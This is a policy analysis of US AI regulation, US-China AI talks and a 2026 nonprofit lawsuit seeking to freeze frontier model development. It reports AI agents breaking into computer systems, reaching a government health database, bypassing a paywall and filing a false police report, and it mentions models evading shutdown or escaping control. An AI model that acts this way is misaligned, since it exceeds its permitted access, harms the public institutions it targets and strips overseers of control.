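Alexander estimated the cost of complying with laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, cost about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a big laboratory would spend $25 million on the same work and compared that with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6, so testing would cost at most 0.1 percent as much as training. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He guessed that the next round of demands might add another 1 percent.

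He also assumed that America had ten times China's computing power, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. A 2 percent increase in training costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, his figures imply a loss of three to six days. Even if the increase were 10 percent, five times his estimate, the loss would be between two weeks and a month.

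Some of this has held up well. He expected the next demands to be outside audits and location checks for chips, and both are now in bills before Congress. His 1 percent figure for them also looks reasonable. The smallest company that would need an IVO spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and 1 percent of that is $33 million, more than the budgets of METR and Apollo combined.

Steinhauser's account of the chip balance is more dated, because Washington has since approved H200 sales to China. He had warned that selling China advanced chips could cut the American lead in compute to about twofold. He is still right that chip sales on that scale would hurt the American position far more than any audit would. A politician who opposes safety rules because of China but supports those sales has misjudged which does more harm.

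The bigger problem is delay, which Alexander included in his 1 percent figure. A rule that delayed every new model by two months would shorten America's lead by two months, however many chips it had. That would be a serious loss, because China's models are months behind, not the one to two years he assumed. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids such delays. Developers could publish their safety reports on the day of release, an IVO's reviews would run alongside their work, and only an emergency order would stop them.

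### Rules that serve both aims

Tracking chips and guarding model weights both help with Steinhauser's two aims. Confidential incident reports probably do too, since they tell the government about break-ins and runaway models without telling Beijing. Outside audits are less clearly helpful. They cost little and might catch a dangerous model early, but they also give more people access to secrets that could leak, so their value depends heavily on how well the IVOs protect themselves.

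Rules on the users of AI are more likely to involve a trade-off between safety and competing with China. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 law, which makes schools, hospitals and employers assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. He thinks such rules slow the adoption of AI, where China hopes to win, and do nothing to prevent loss of control. This is awkward for Steinhauser because his defence of state AI laws covers these rules as well as those on frontier AI. He can reasonably defend consumer protection for its own sake, but it is harder to present as a way to beat China.

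The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Alliance backs, would let the homeland security secretary slow or shut down a model that evades shutdown orders, escapes control, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This power is the most direct answer to Steinhauser's main fear. But foreign governments are already wary of how much control the US government has over the American models they use, and some may prefer a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

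Alexander's estimate covers disclosure and testing but not a halt to development. The freeze that the Alliance asked a court to order in November 2026 would set America back relative to China by as long as it lasted, unless China also stopped.

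## An agreement with Beijing and a lawsuit to freeze new models

Getting China to stop as well would take diplomacy, which Steinhauser had called for two months before the lawsuit. Politico's cybersecurity newsletter of 14 September 2026 reported his call for an agreement between the United States and China on governing AI. He has said little on the record about what the agreement should cover or how each country would verify the other's compliance.

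Those details matter because an emergency hotline would leave the race as it is, while a verified limit on training, which Kokotajlo wants, would suspend its most dangerous part. Steinhauser's worry about loss of control suggests he would favor a limit, since a hotline would not stop anyone from building a system they cannot control. But this is an inference from his other statements, and he may have had something more modest in mind.

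### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry later confirmed this. AI was a minor topic at the summit. It came up briefly in public comments, with little sign of progress, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The leaders also agreed on a new phrase to describe the overall relationship, "constructive strategic stability". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* treats it as a small step from earlier wording.

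Reuters' sources expected the first round of talks before Xi's return visit, planned for 24 September, so Steinhauser's call was well timed. Expectations were low. The Washington Examiner quoted a prediction that the two sides would solve no major problems and try to define basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Washington also planned to raise cyberattacks directed by AI, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

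Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Such a system could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. But it only works if somebody notices the incident, and the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit say OpenAI took days to discover its agents' July break-in. The alert system would not slow development in either country, which is probably why the administration can accept it, since Trump objects that slowing down would help China catch up.

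The administration also dislikes international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. His speech suggests that this White House would resist a deal that limited what American companies may build, but it does not rule out a deal between two countries, which would not be global governance.

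### What a deal would need

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting the talks to cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would suit the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants strong chip controls and whose founder wants a deal with Beijing.

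Beijing may not accept that separation. Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips most, so chips are the obvious thing for Beijing to demand in return for a promise to hold back. China may also feel little need to bargain. Da Wei, who directs a security centre at Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing now sees itself as an equal and worries less about American containment. The Next Web infers that China therefore has less reason to give up leverage, such as rare earths, for "a monitoring agreement it never asked for".

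Checking compliance would be hard too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified American process, but it is voluntary and focuses on cyber risks. In China, at least eight bodies have a stake, including the army, and none has clear authority. The two countries have had trouble even with talks, which are much easier. According to Brookings, a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical ones.

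A limit on training would be easier to check than a promise about safety, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. The location tracking that Congress is considering for American chips could help, but it would not cover Huawei's chips, and Chinese buyers already worry about the security of American ones.

### The claim under California law

The Alliance filed the lawsuit with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, three nonprofits that work to hold technology companies accountable. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX. The lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was attorney general of New Jersey until January 2026, Swenson reported.

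No federal law forbids building a dangerous AI model, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They name five such practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, so that each version helps build the next
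- trying to build AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that all this is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community, such as polluting a river. A private plaintiff normally has to show a loss of its own. The four groups claim that the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Swenson.

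The first two practices concern development, and the other three concern deployment. The suit therefore covers much more than past break-ins. As the plaintiffs read the law, a company could stop its agents from hacking anyone and still violate it by trying to build superintelligence.

### The incidents and the warnings

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in, which the plaintiffs blame on hundreds of OpenAI agents. Several companies then reportedly investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. In the plaintiffs' four examples, agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

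Among these examples, getting around a paywall is a minor offence compared with entering a health database. All the named examples involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. For the other three companies, the complaint's opening pages rely more on statements by their leaders and researchers. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta listed keeping control of superintelligence among his "concerns".

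A lawyer could make better use of a statement from Anthropic. Two days before the suit, the company told prospective investors in a filing that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies have to be careful about what they put in such filings, so Anthropic would find it awkward to call the danger imaginary in court. But admitting a future risk does not amount to admitting that the work is unlawful now.

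### The order sought and where the case stands

According to Swenson, the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. A Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), describes the request as one for an order against further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Neither report mentions a condition that would end the freeze.

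Some state governments have asked courts for less. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by 13 November. In October, eight states sued the company, seeking among other things to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Under either order, OpenAI could resume development once it met the condition.

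Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. The suit is unlikely to succeed. Even before the nonprofits filed, lawyers were sceptical about suing over an AI catastrophe that has not happened yet, as the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates. The July break-in and the later incidents help the nonprofits' case because they are harms that have already occurred, but they support ordering companies to contain their agents more than ordering them to stop building new models. A state judge may also be reluctant to set national policy on a technology that Congress has left mostly unregulated.

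The suit could still have an effect without a freeze. After Florida made its request, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its strongest models until further safeguards were in place, Claims Journal reported. He also asked for rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The timing does not prove that Florida caused the pause, but the pause shows that a leading laboratory will sometimes stop without a court order.

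A court order would also bind all five companies to slow down without a private agreement among them. Some of their chief executives have supported slowing down, but rivals who agree to do so together risk breaking antitrust law. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused four of the five of making such an agreement, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The court order would address Steinhauser's complaint that racing companies cut corners, at least among those five.

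### What a freeze would do to the American lead

The order would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which is Trump's objection in its most concrete form. Claims Journal reports that the same fear has kept his administration from regulating AI on a large scale. Chinese models are only months behind, so a freeze of that length would erase the American lead if Chinese laboratories kept up their pace.

Chinese developers might not keep up their pace during a freeze. If the White House is right that they distil American models on an industrial scale, a freeze would leave them with no newer American model to copy, so they would find it easier to catch up than to pull ahead.

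One possible reply to Trump is that chip controls would protect the American position during a freeze. Scott Alexander makes the closest argument, though he was only saying that America's advantage in computing power leaves plenty of room for ordinary safety rules. A freeze on new models would not by itself move any chips to China, so American companies could restart with far more of them than their Chinese rivals. A short freeze therefore looks recoverable, but the argument is much weaker for an open-ended one, which would give Huawei years to expand.

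A freeze could also weaken the controls. If five of the world's largest AI developers stopped training new models, American demand for Nvidia's chips would fall, though running existing models would still take a lot of them. Nvidia would then have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China.

The Alliance gave a different reply in its July 2025 letter, warning that rogue systems could leave American data and infrastructure exposed. If an uncontrolled model harms its builder first, stopping is a form of self-defence. The incidents in the complaint fit this argument quite well, since three of the four later targets were American public institutions. Mark Beall's view that the race to superintelligence can only be survived leads to a similar conclusion.

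But the same reasoning applies to a Chinese system. If losing control would endanger everyone, Americans are not safe just because their own companies have stopped. Suppose American labs would otherwise reach the dangerous point first, with Chinese labs six months behind. An American freeze would then postpone the danger by about six months, plus however much Chinese progress slowed without American models to learn from. That would not be much time, though it could be valuable if researchers used it to work out how to control such systems.

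This is why the shared danger is a better argument for talking to Beijing than for stopping alone. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren look for common cause with China specifically on the risk of losing control of AI. They are hard to dismiss as soft on China, since Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff and Beall used to work on AI strategy at the Pentagon.

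Kokotajlo comes closest to saying that a halt could open the way to a deal, but he proposes a slowdown that both governments agree on and verify. That supports Steinhauser's September call better than the November lawsuit. An American halt might still help by persuading Beijing that Washington's talk of danger is sincere and not a pretext for holding China back. But a pause is most useful in a negotiation when one side can offer it in exchange for something and withdraw it if the other side cheats. American diplomats could do neither with an order from a San Francisco judge, because Beijing would get the pause without giving anything in return, and Trump could not promise to extend it or threaten to end it.

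The United States could freeze American firms and stay ahead of China only if the freeze were short or China froze too. The court can decide how long an order lasts, but it has no power over Chinese laboratories.

### A change of remedy

Steinhauser's view of the danger has barely changed. He was already calling for safeguards on AI in June 2025, and a month later the Alliance accepted that its demands might slow laboratories down. In an undated remark, he said that you do not build AGI without understanding how to control it. Taken literally, that already implies a halt whenever that understanding is missing. Many events in the second half of 2026 would have confirmed this view for anyone who held it in 2025.

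He and his group have changed what they want done about the danger. The Alliance said after its launch that it was not calling for a halt to AI innovation. As late as June 2026, Steinhauser backed independent verification organisations, which make sense only if companies keep building models for them to check. Five months later, his group asked a court to stop five companies from building new ones. The break-ins explain the change, but the lawsuit reflects a new policy. Under the old one, the group would have responded to the July incident by calling for stricter testing and containment.

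It is less clear how the change affects his view of China. The Associated Press and Reuters quoted the complaint, not Steinhauser, and he has said little on the record about how a freeze fits with staying ahead of China. He called for an agreement before the lawsuit, which suggests he already doubted that America could make itself safe by staying ahead. The freeze would fit well with an agreement that limited training in both countries. So far the two requests are separate, since a judge in San Francisco will rule on the freeze and any agreement is up to the two governments.
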